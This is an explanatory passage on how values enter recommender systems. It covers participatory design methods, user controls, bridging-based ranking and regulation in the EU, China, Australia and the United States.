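Value-sensitive design is a way of building technology in which designers consider the values of the people it affects from the start. Batya Friedman, who sorted computer biases by origin with Helen Nissenbaum, is one of its founders. They combine conceptual work on what a value means in a particular product, empirical work on what people want and how the product affects them, and technical work on the product itself.

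*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Jonathan Stray and 21 co-authors, applies this approach to recommenders. They compiled about thirty relevant values, from privacy and mental health to tradition and labour, by merging four earlier lists and discussing the result at a workshop with about 40 people. Almost all participants were based in the United States. The organisers had expected this, so they also drew on the feminist ethic of care and on African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds among people.

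Their main example is a news recommender whose designers want readers to understand several political perspectives. It shows how a value becomes a working feature:

1. **Definition.** "Diversity" could mean a mix of topics, publishers or opinions. The designers settle on "productive" diversity, in which people disagree in ways that are ultimately constructive.
2. **Measure.** Human raters look at sets of articles and answer a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" A model learns from their answers to rate new sets.
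3. **Design change.** The designers could show articles from other viewpoints below each story, or they could change the ranking. Changing the ranking is harder, because diversity belongs to a whole list and not to any one article. With 100 candidates and ten places, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, so the software can't score them all.
4. **Test.** The team runs the usual trials on stored data and live users. It also needs surveys and long-term fieldwork to find out whether readers become more tolerant.

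The last step is necessary because the plan assumes that readers now see too little variety and that more variety would make them more tolerant, and the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. A team could therefore raise its diversity score for years without achieving its goal. A measure can also be more accurate for some users than for others. If older people read more slowly, for instance, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how much they like what they see.

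This process is realistic, but it starts after the most contentious decision, which is what values to favour. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* assumes that a company has already chosen to favour diversity, and calls ranking competing values a major open problem. The method makes the designers' choices easier to examine, but the designers still make them, and a company that cared only about viewing time could follow the same four steps.

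### The groups a recommender affects

A song recommendation affects people besides the listener. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes how to judge a recommender from several points of view, an approach called multistakeholder evaluation. On a music service, the stakeholders include the listeners, the artists and labels who provide the songs, the songwriters who earn royalties, the venues where recommended artists might play, and the company itself. Regulators may also have an interest.

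The evaluators first identify the stakeholders, then ask what each group values, turn those values into measures, and combine the measures if they need an overall verdict. To find out what listeners value, they interview a varied sample until new interviews stop producing new values. The interviews can show that the list of values is fairly complete for the people sampled, but not how many listeners hold each value or what they would give up for it.

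Those trade-offs come up in the final stage. Suppose a service is choosing between two versions of its recommender, both scored out of 100 (the scores here are invented).

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Listener satisfaction | 80 | 70 |
| Exposure for lesser-known artists | 20 | 45 |
| Total if satisfaction counts for 80% and exposure for 20% | 68 | 65 |
| Total if satisfaction counts for 60% and exposure for 40% | 56 | 60 |

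Version A wins with the first set of weights and version B with the second. The service could instead require an exposure score of at least 30, which would rule out version A however much listeners liked it. Burke and colleagues describe both approaches, along with others in which software learns the trade-off from experts' judgements. They want stakeholders to help set the weights and requirements, because the numbers don't determine which group should accept a worse result.

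One of their illustrations shows how a company could consider two groups and still put itself first. A simulated system recommends the most profitable items whose predicted rating for a user is above a minimum. If the minimum is 4.9, the system has few profitable items to choose from, and if it is 3.0, users reject many of the suggestions. Profit is highest at 4.5, so the system uses that. Users' interests affect the result only to the extent that users would refuse a bad recommendation.

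Asking people what they value still leaves designers to decide what to do with the answers. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the multistakeholder guide, argue that current practice overwhelmingly reflects "the designers' notions" of a good recommender. Users mostly take part as test subjects, often only through their clicks in an A/B test. They can show that they prefer version A to version B, but they can't propose version C or object to what the test measures. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, artists and others to help design the system and its tests. They draw on participatory design, which began in Scandinavia to give workers a say over the technology in their workplaces.

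Letting affected groups help choose a recommender's values has worked on a small scale. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites a recommender that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped define its ranking formula. But that system had a few identifiable groups and one practical task. A video platform with a billion users would have to choose representatives for people who have little in common and may not know the process exists.

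KInIT's *Project HERMES* offers one way to decide whom to invite. It sorted stakeholders into four categories by how strongly a recommender affected their values and how much influence they had over its design. It then gave priority in the workshops to groups with much at stake but little influence.

Participants then rated the importance of 31 values on a five-point scale, which gave a top ten for each group. Business participants favoured organisational goals and efficiency, while people outside the company put more weight on well-being and effects on society. Developers favoured values they could measure, such as accuracy and transparency. The priorities therefore depended on who took part. If only developers had attended, the plan might have left out values that are hard to measure, without anyone having argued against them.

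To turn the results into software, the project followed a sequence based on van de Poel's work, moving from values to norms, design requirements, and finally technical solutions. For example, a team might start with autonomy, adopt the norm that users should be able to leave a topic behind, require that a user's rejection of a topic last, and build a filter to enforce that requirement. People who agree that autonomy matters may still disagree about the filter.

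Companies have little reason to share this power. Burke and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said they had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would help. Platforms also worry that if they explain their measures to artists or publishers, some will use the information to game the ranking. Agreement among some technical studies is also weaker evidence than it seemed. KInIT examined five publications on recommenders that pursue several goals at once and found that researchers had reused one another's code and repeated its errors.

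### Users with controls

Instead of choosing representatives, a platform could let users speak for themselves. Some researchers have given users sliders for individual values, and Meta now lets people describe what they want in their own words. Meta launched this feature, "Your Algorithm", on Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and on Facebook in October 2026, according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. A user might ask for more local news and fewer disaster videos. A large language model interprets the request, sometimes after a follow-up question, and Meta says the recommendations can change within the same session.

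Such controls can affect only the people who use them, and on most platforms that is still a few percent of users. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. One platform in the review by Cunningham and colleagues raised participation up to tenfold through steps such as putting the control on every post.

People may also not know that a control exists. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% had never heard of its "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 83% (about 46% of everyone surveyed) said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. This figure and the platforms' much lower ones may both be right, because someone who pressed the button once, years ago, could count as a user in the survey but not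 in a company's record of active use.

Liu and colleagues ran test accounts that each watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics and then tried to get rid of the topic. The "Not interested" button removed an average of 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page, more than disliking videos, deleting them from the viewing history or choosing "Don't recommend channel". None of these methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. Users who knew about "Not interested" rated its effectiveness at only 3.4 out of 5 and thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, the opposite of what the test accounts showed.

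The results of an earlier Mozilla study by Ricks and McCrosky agreed with the users. Volunteers pressed a "Stop Recommending" button in a browser extension, which secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons for them, and "Don't recommend channel" worked best. Liu and colleagues note that the volunteers could have kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. Liu and colleagues' own test accounts never did that, which makes their results easier to interpret but less representative of ordinary use. They collected their data in August 2022, so YouTube's buttons may work differently now.

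### When a wish conflicts with a habit

If Ben asks for fewer shouting matches and then watches one to the end, the system has to treat either the request or the viewing as better evidence of what he wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the ordinary ranking score:

new score = ordinary score + w × fit with the request

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Suppose the shouting match has an ordinary score of 0.50 and a fit of 0, while the video about the detour has an ordinary score of 0.30 and a fit of 1.

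| | Shouting match | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| w = 0.3, after Ben watches more shouting matches | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With w at 0.1, the system takes Ben's request into account but still puts the shouting match first. With w at 0.3, the detour comes first until his later viewing raises the shouting match's ordinary score to 0.70. The system then in effect overrides his request, even though neither the request nor its weight has changed. In the experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined the items' positions in two rankings instead of their raw scores because this worked better, but the same conflict can arise.

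Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for film fans, tried the system. They felt more in control and more satisfied than with the usual filters for genre and decade, and their engagement did not fall. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study was small and people who rate films for fun are probably better than most at describing what they want. Users can also misjudge how much control they have. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users did not notice the large effects of controls that worked.

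Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks that some user requests should not be weighed against behaviour at all. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction could gradually lose its effect. Trattner wants an explicit request to pause or remove a topic to last for its stated period unless the user changes it. The request would then act as a filter instead of another number added in the formula. A softer request to "show less" could still adapt to later behaviour.

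How long a request lasts is also a design decision. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make requests to the algorithm in a public post, and the effect lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That is long enough for a fan who wants more basketball posts during a big game, but too short for someone who never wants to see gambling advice again.

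Giving priority to a user's stated wish can also do harm. Suppose a platform can infer that a user who asks for dieting videos has an eating disorder, and research shows that such videos make people in her position worse. Refusing her would put the designers' view of her welfare above her own, but complying could worsen her illness. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* leaves open whether the platform may, or even should, refuse.

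Other users don't know what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most controls assume the user can name the adjustment she wants, when she may only feel that something is wrong with her feed. Meta's follow-up questions might help, but whoever designs them would influence what she requests. Controls also do little about harm to other people. A user who enjoys a false rumour has no reason to ask for less of it, and some users report or block posts strategically to push them down in other people's feeds.

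### A market of feeds

All these controls adjust a system that the platform built. Supporters of an open market want users to be able to replace the ranking altogether, which Bluesky already allows. An outside developer can run a program that chooses and orders posts, and when a user opens that feed, the program sends Bluesky a list of posts to display. The user could have one feed for local news and another for pictures of birds, without leaving the network or losing the accounts they follow.

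The Bluesky experiment by William Brady and colleagues showed that outsiders can run rival feeds, but the researchers assigned people to feeds, so the results don't show which ones people would choose. Language models make it easier to build a feed. Malki and others, cited by Carroll and colleagues, used language models to create custom Bluesky feeds and concluded that people need to make small changes while reading, instead of building a feed as a separate task.

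Privacy is a bigger obstacle on a network where many posts are not public. Ben can agree to let an outside company rank his Facebook feed, but his friends have not agreed to share the photographs and messages in it that they meant for a small group. If the company sees only public posts, it can't rank the rest. Ben also has to trust another business with a record of his behaviour if the company sees what he clicks.

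One partial answer is a federated recommender, which learns from data that stays under users' control instead of in a central store. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial in which users of such a system could choose more diverse recommendations. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations and 62.1% of the more diverse ones. The paper concludes that diversity works best as an option. That may be right, but comparing clicks assumes that clicks show which recommendations are good, and an alternative feed might be meant to avoid that assumption.

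Running a feed also costs money. If a small non-profit wanted a language model to judge 1,700 candidate posts for each of 10,000 users, ten times a day, it would need 170 million judgements a day. Judging each post once for everybody would save money but make the feed less personal. *CTRL-Rec* reduces the cost by training a cheaper model to imitate a language model's judgements, so that a new request needs only one calculation by a language model. A popular feed still needs servers and staff, so its developer may turn to advertising or subscriptions and then face some of the same commercial pressures as the platform.

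Finally, a market in feeds could make individual users happier and still leave society more divided, because people choose feeds for their own reasons and nobody in the market is responsible for relations between groups. On Twitter, for example, a feed built from users' stated wishes showed them less content from the other political side. A feed designed to reduce partisan hostility would probably attract people who already disliked hostility, while the angriest users chose something else.

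### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, and gives less weight to enthusiasm from only one side. A simple version multiplies the approval rates of different groups, much as the commonality measure multiplies users' familiarity with a category.

Suppose the people on the north and south banks of Ana's river are arguing about the closed bridge. The two groups are the same size, and all the figures are invented.

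| Post | North bank approval | South bank approval | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The south bank should pay for the repair" | 95% | 15% | 55% | 0.14 |
| A map of the detour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A false report that the bridge will reopen on Monday | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| A true report that the closure mainly hurts the south bank | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.16 |

If the system ranks by average approval, the demand for money beats the map. If it multiplies the two rates, the map wins easily.

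The best-known working example is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which volunteers on X write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. It doesn't ask raters about their politics. Instead, it uses a form of matrix factorisation to infer their viewpoints from how they rate:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

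If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term explains most of its good ratings, and the note's helpfulness number stays low. The number rises if both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain those ratings. The system displays notes whose helpfulness number is high enough.

Some evidence links agreement across groups with quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be better, and to use more helpful and respectful language, than those with a uniform audience. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes with support from both sides were rated as more helpful and did better at correcting false information. Neither finding shows what would happen if a whole feed used the rule. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested feeds that favoured posts likely to appeal to both American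 parties, but the small reduction in hostility it found is an average that includes feeds built on other principles.

The bridge example shows that agreement is not the same as truth. The false report scores highest because everyone would like the bridge to reopen on Monday. Fact-checking could remove that post, but it would not help the true report about the south bank, which scores barely higher than the demand for money. That low score is also unjust if the north bank has more money and political influence, because the rule then lets people who benefit from an unfair arrangement hold back complaints about it. The south bank can hold back the north's posts too, but that does little to help people who need something to change.

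A supporter could answer that engagement ranking doesn't reward truth or justice either, and that a platform can use bridging for only part of the score. These are good reasons to test bridging, especially for narrow tasks such as choosing notes. But the designers would still have to decide which division to bridge. Community Notes uses the division that best explains disagreement among its raters, which may be party in the United States and language in Kyrgyzstan. The approval of a group too small to affect the main division might hardly count.

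### Who sets the options

Each of these schemes depends on earlier choices. Somebody decides whom to invite to the workshop, how a language model should interpret "respectful", which feeds appear at the top of the menu, and which groups a bridging rule should recognise. A company could pass such questions to a panel of citizens, an approach that *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* mentions for choosing a measure. Somebody would still have to select the panel, write its briefing and decide which questions it may answer. A second panel could make those decisions, but somebody would have to organise that one too.

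Someone has to make the final choice of values, and it matters who. If a company publishes its measures and lets outsiders challenge them, more people share in the choice than if an engineer sets a weight in private. Even with open measures, whoever sets the defaults has a lot of power. When Meta hid like counts by default, most people overrode the setting, but about a third of users kept it.

In the *CTRL-Rec* formula, w sets the balance between Ben's request and his habits. Carroll and colleagues expect the platform to set w, but suggest that users could set it themselves. If Ben got a slider for w, somebody at the company would still have to choose its range and starting value.

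## What laws require of recommender systems

Governments can take some of these choices away from companies, or make companies account for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms choose their own values, but requires them to explain how they rank content and to reduce certain harms. China requires platforms to promote values chosen by the state. Australia plans to let users turn the ranking off. American courts have asked whether a ranking is the platform's own speech.

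### What European platforms must disclose

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Six of the act's articles matter most for recommenders.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender in plain language |
| 34 | Assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including risks from the recommender |
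| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Explain its algorithms to regulators on request, and give approved researchers data |

Article 27 comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose their values. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must list the criteria that are "most significant" in deciding what a user sees and give the reasons for their relative importance. But the article doesn't require platforms to disclose the weights. A company could write that its feed considers "how likely you are to reply" because the company values conversation, without revealing whether a reply counts as much as two likes or 27.

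Article 38 uses EU privacy law's definition of profiling, which covers automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms usually comply by offering a chronological feed. A list of the country's most popular videos would also qualify, although it would favour majority tastes. The article therefore rules out one basis for ranking and leaves the platform to choose another.

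How a platform presents the option can matter as much as whether it exists. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people who chose the unprofiled feed to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Meta said it would appeal.

Under Article 40, approved researchers can request non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks. They could apply only from late October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the article neither mentions source code nor excludes it. If researchers obtain code this way, it may still have gaps like the 13 in X's voluntary release.

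### The first official audits

Article 37 requires an outside firm to check a platform's compliance every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues read four of the first reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for checks other than audits of past financial statements. It gives them five main ways of gathering evidence: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure themselves. These methods suit a company's payment controls, because a rule that two managers must approve every large payment will probably still apply next month. They suit a recommender less well, because it keeps learning from new data and may behave differently next month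 even if nobody rewrites a rule.

The firms checked users' control over their recommendations in quite different ways.

| Platform | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|
| YouTube | They changed the settings and saw that the recommendations changed |
| Facebook and Instagram | They confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach |
| TikTok | They could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |

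YouTube's auditors tested behaviour but didn't report how large the effect was. If Ben turns off a setting, it has influenced his feed whether five of his next 100 recommendations change or 95 do. Meta's auditors checked for a working control panel, which is even weaker evidence of what the controls do.

TikTok's auditors reached a negative conclusion on this point, while the other platforms passed. Solarova and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Auditors who admitted they couldn't verify something tended to reach negative conclusions, while those who made confident claims with little published support reached positive ones. For example, EY wrote that YouTube classified users as minors or adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. In its audit of Meta, EY accepted the ages users had stated.

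The Facebook and Instagram audit reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions. Some overlap is natural, because the same firm audited both services, and the services belong to one company and may share settings and staff. But people use the two apps differently, so audits that tested what each recommender showed its users would be unlikely to produce almost the same text.

Each platform also chooses and pays its auditor. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which a firm that depends on a platform's business becomes reluctant to criticise it. They mention rotating the firms or setting up publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. They don't show that any of the four reports was biased for this reason, and KPMG's refusal to endorse TikTok's settings suggests that a paid auditor can still reach conclusions its client dislikes. Auditors also depend on platforms for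 information, which is risky because a platform's explanations can be false, as TikTok's were for accounts that had never commented.

The study covers user controls, advertising and the protection of minors, but not the auditors' work on systemic risks. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the audit reports, and confidential annexes may describe more testing. They also develop sock-puppet audits, so they have a professional interest in finding that accountants' methods fall short. They propose adding behavioural tests to the yearly audits rather than replacing those audits, since test accounts can't check a company's security or its complaints process.

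### Testing one article with pairs of teenagers and adults

Three of the four researchers then ran such a test with a larger team. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) examined Article 28(2), which bans profiling-based advertising to minors. They created four pairs of TikTok accounts with German locations. In each pair, one account posed as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender and interest. Three pairs followed beauty, fitness and gaming. The team dropped the fourth, which followed politics, because neither the software nor the human checkers could label its videos reliably.

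Each account spent one day searching for videos on its topic and watching, liking and saving them. It then used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025, watching videos on that topic and skipping the rest. The six accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model classified 1,346 of them as commercial and sorted those into advertisements bought from TikTok, promotions labelled by the creator, and unlabelled promotions. In a manual check of 113 videos, the model had identified the type correctly about 90% of the time.

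To measure profiling, the researchers calculated

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share on that topic among ads shown to same-age accounts with other interests

The second term accounts for topics that are common on TikTok regardless of who is watching. The table gives the effect in percentage points, with labelled and unlabelled promotions combined.

| Account | Ads bought from TikTok | Other promotions |
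|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | −23.8 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | +16.4 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | none shown | +83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | +10.4 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | +33.3 | +93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | +14.4 | +87.3 |

The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on bought advertisements. The best evidence is that the minors received so few of them. For example, the adult account interested in fitness saw 301, while the matching minor account saw none. The evidence that the remaining ads were not profiled is too thin to settle the matter, because the study used only three pairs of accounts and the three minors saw only 28 ads between them. One result suggests profiling. Three of the seven ads shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with two of 21 for the other minors, a gap of 33.3 percentage points. The researchers' test marks this gap as significant, but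 an exact calculation for such small numbers gives a probability of about 8% that chance would produce a gap this large.

The figures for other promotions are far too large to be due to chance. These promotions fall outside the ban because the DSA defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. The ban applies if a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show a lipstick video to a 16-year-old, but not if the company pays a creator to praise the lipstick and TikTok's recommender shows the teenager that video because she likes beauty videos. Creators had labelled only eight of the 148 promotions that reached the beauty-loving minor outside TikTok's own advertising system.

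The accounts had liked and saved videos on one topic, so the recommender sent them more, and many of those were promotions. The adult accounts showed a similar pattern, so the finding doesn't mean that TikTok singled out minors for marketing. The paper reports that profiling of minors was five to eight times as strong as in adults' formal advertising, but this compares the ordinary recommender with a separate advertising system. It would help to know how often non-promotional videos also matched each account's interest. If 90% of those did too, the recommender would be treating promotions the same as other videos.

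Even so, the audit shows that a platform can comply with the article while its recommender does much of what the article was meant to prevent. An inspection of TikTok's advertising settings could have missed this.

### The fine on X

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describe three grounds:

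- X sold blue checkmarks in a way that misled users about who was behind an account.
- Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and left out information that researchers needed.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

None of these breaches concerned the ranking of posts. X's earlier code boosted posts by users who paid for a checkmark, but the Commission objected to the checkmark as a deceptive sign of identity. The breach on research access is indirectly relevant to ranking, because outsiders need data to find out how it works. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

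A separate case does concern X's recommender. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the language model connected to X's feed, and widened an investigation it had opened in 2023 to cover the risks of X's recommender, including its move to a system based on Grok. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the Grok investigation as a test for the law.

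### TikTok's rabbit holes

The Commission has gone furthest against TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that the app's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay and the personalised recommender. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July.

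On 6 November, EU regulators announced a third kind of case, about "rabbit holes". They argued that when someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, TikTok's feed shows them more, and that the repetition can be harmful even if each video is permitted. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

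The Commission's reasoning contradicts part of the mirror argument. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that TikTok's system treats repeated viewing of such videos as "positive signs of interest". Someone may watch ten videos about weight loss because she is anxious, and later wish the feed had stopped showing them.

TikTok's own risk assessment helped the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the company dealt with what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content". TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations could narrow what people saw and that repeated viewing could affect their well-being. It then gave one rating to a broad category of "online engagement risks" that also included dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It rated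 the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after.

A single rating for so many problems makes it hard to tell how serious TikTok thought the recommender's part was. Isola also finds that the evidence for the lower rating doesn't fit the main safeguard, "dispersion" models meant to avoid long runs of similar videos that are allowed but could do harm in bulk. To show that the remaining risk was only medium, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules. But even if TikTok removed a thousand videos that encourage self-harm, a lonely teenager could still see 30 permitted videos about loneliness in one evening, and the removal count wouldn't reflect that. TikTok also didn't say how many similar videos in a row it tolerates.

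A better measure would be the length of such runs with and without the dispersion model, which TikTok could find with an A/B test. The Commission would also need evidence that the runs do harm. Few people dispute that a recommender shows users more of what they watch, but this doesn't establish how much worse users feel as a result.

All these findings are preliminary. A company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion, compared with the €120 million fine for X. In early December 2026, the cases stood as follows.

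| Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access | Fined; corrective plan accepted |
| X | Recommender and Grok | Investigation |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |

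A further preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December concerned scam advertisements, not ranking.

### China's "mainstream values"

China's government punished companies over the values in their feeds before it had a rule specifically for recommender systems. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, saying the product had departed from "socialist core values". He had previously presented the company's news app as a technology business that didn't need an editor's values, but he now promised to build correct values into its technology and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

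The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies made this a general duty in rules that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires providers of recommendation algorithms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a common official phrase for uplifting material that supports social harmony and the Communist Party's aims. Article 11 requires them to actively show material that fits mainstream values in prominent places such as home screens, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. In effect, the state requires the ranking score to include a term that depends on a post's content, regardless of whether Ben would like it.

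Other articles resemble laws elsewhere. Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels that describe their interests. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending. They must also protect delivery workers when algorithms assign their orders. A company whose recommender could influence public opinion must register it with the regulator. The first public list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The published entries described the algorithms briefly but did not include their weights.

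The fines are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the regulator can also suspend a service from posting new material, and a company can lose a whole product, as happened with Neihan Duanzi. Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns. In one that began in November 2024, officials told platforms to correct algorithms that trapped users in narrow "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists or charged some customers more than others. In September 2025 the regulator disciplined Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as RedNote, for filling the top of its trending list with celebrity gossip. The regulator judged the material unworthy of that position and didn't need to show that it was false or had hurt anyone.

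The rules don't define mainstream values, so companies must infer them from official statements and from what happens to competitors. A cautious company will probably promote more official material, and demote more doubtful material, than the regulator would demand. Outsiders would struggle to tell whose values a Chinese feed reflects. If state news ranks first, the company might be obeying an order, guessing what officials want, or responding to readers. The feed would embody the state's values under van de Poel's test if engineers designed it to promote those values and it did promote them.

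### The right to switch the ranking off

In September 2026 the Australian government proposed a scheme called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms would have to offer everyone over 16 a choice between personalised recommendations and posts only from accounts they follow, and would have to tell new and existing users about this choice. Australia had already barred children under 16 from social media. *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* (Jungco, 2026) reports penalties of up to A$109.2 million (about US$79 million).

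The Australian plan assumes that each user is the best judge of what her feed should contain, and that the accounts she follows fairly express that judgement. It partly overlaps with Article 38 of the DSA. A list of the country's most popular videos would satisfy the European rule because it uses no profiling, but not the Australian one, because it isn't limited to followed accounts. A feed could also satisfy the Australian rule but not the European one if it showed only followed accounts but ordered their posts by predicted engagement, as X's "Following" feed reportedly began doing in 2025. Unless the final law also regulates the order of posts, a user could avoid strangers' posts and still have her friends' posts ranked with the same weights.

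Earlier evidence suggests that the effect will depend on how platforms present the choice. Few people use an option in a menu, so more would probably switch if a screen made everyone choose before continuing. Leaving the ranked feed may also have little effect, as in the 2023 experiment on X, if users keep following accounts that the algorithm helped them find.

The EU is moving partly in the same direction. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let people disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. The Commission estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Counting that time as harm is a value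 judgement, and a recommender designed to treat an extra hour of viewing as a success reflects the opposite one.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stronger limits on manipulative design. Her objection also applies to the Australian plan, because people who have trouble stopping would have to interrupt their scrolling to find the setting.

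### Ranking as speech in American courts

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, and its courts have mostly dealt with recommenders under two older rules. The First Amendment to the Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech, including a private editor's choice of what to publish. Section 230 of a 1996 law prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

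In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate and rank posts. The Texas law, for example, barred platforms from removing or demoting posts for the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the laws interfered with the platforms' expression. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state can't override those standards to create what it considers a better balance of views.

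In a footnote to the opinion, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about whether a program expresses anyone's view if it simply gives each user whatever it predicts she will like.

Real ranking formulas both apply independent standards and respond to users. When Facebook stopped using predicted comments to rank political posts higher, it applied a view about politics. When it predicts whether Ben will like a photograph of a bridge, it follows his behaviour, although someone still decided how much a like should count. A court that took the footnote literally would have to decide whether a weight is an independent standard or just part of responding to users. The earlier example of three videos suggests it is a standard, since the same behaviour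 produced three different rankings. The Court's discussion doesn't resolve the question because it relied mainly on platforms' written rules about content.

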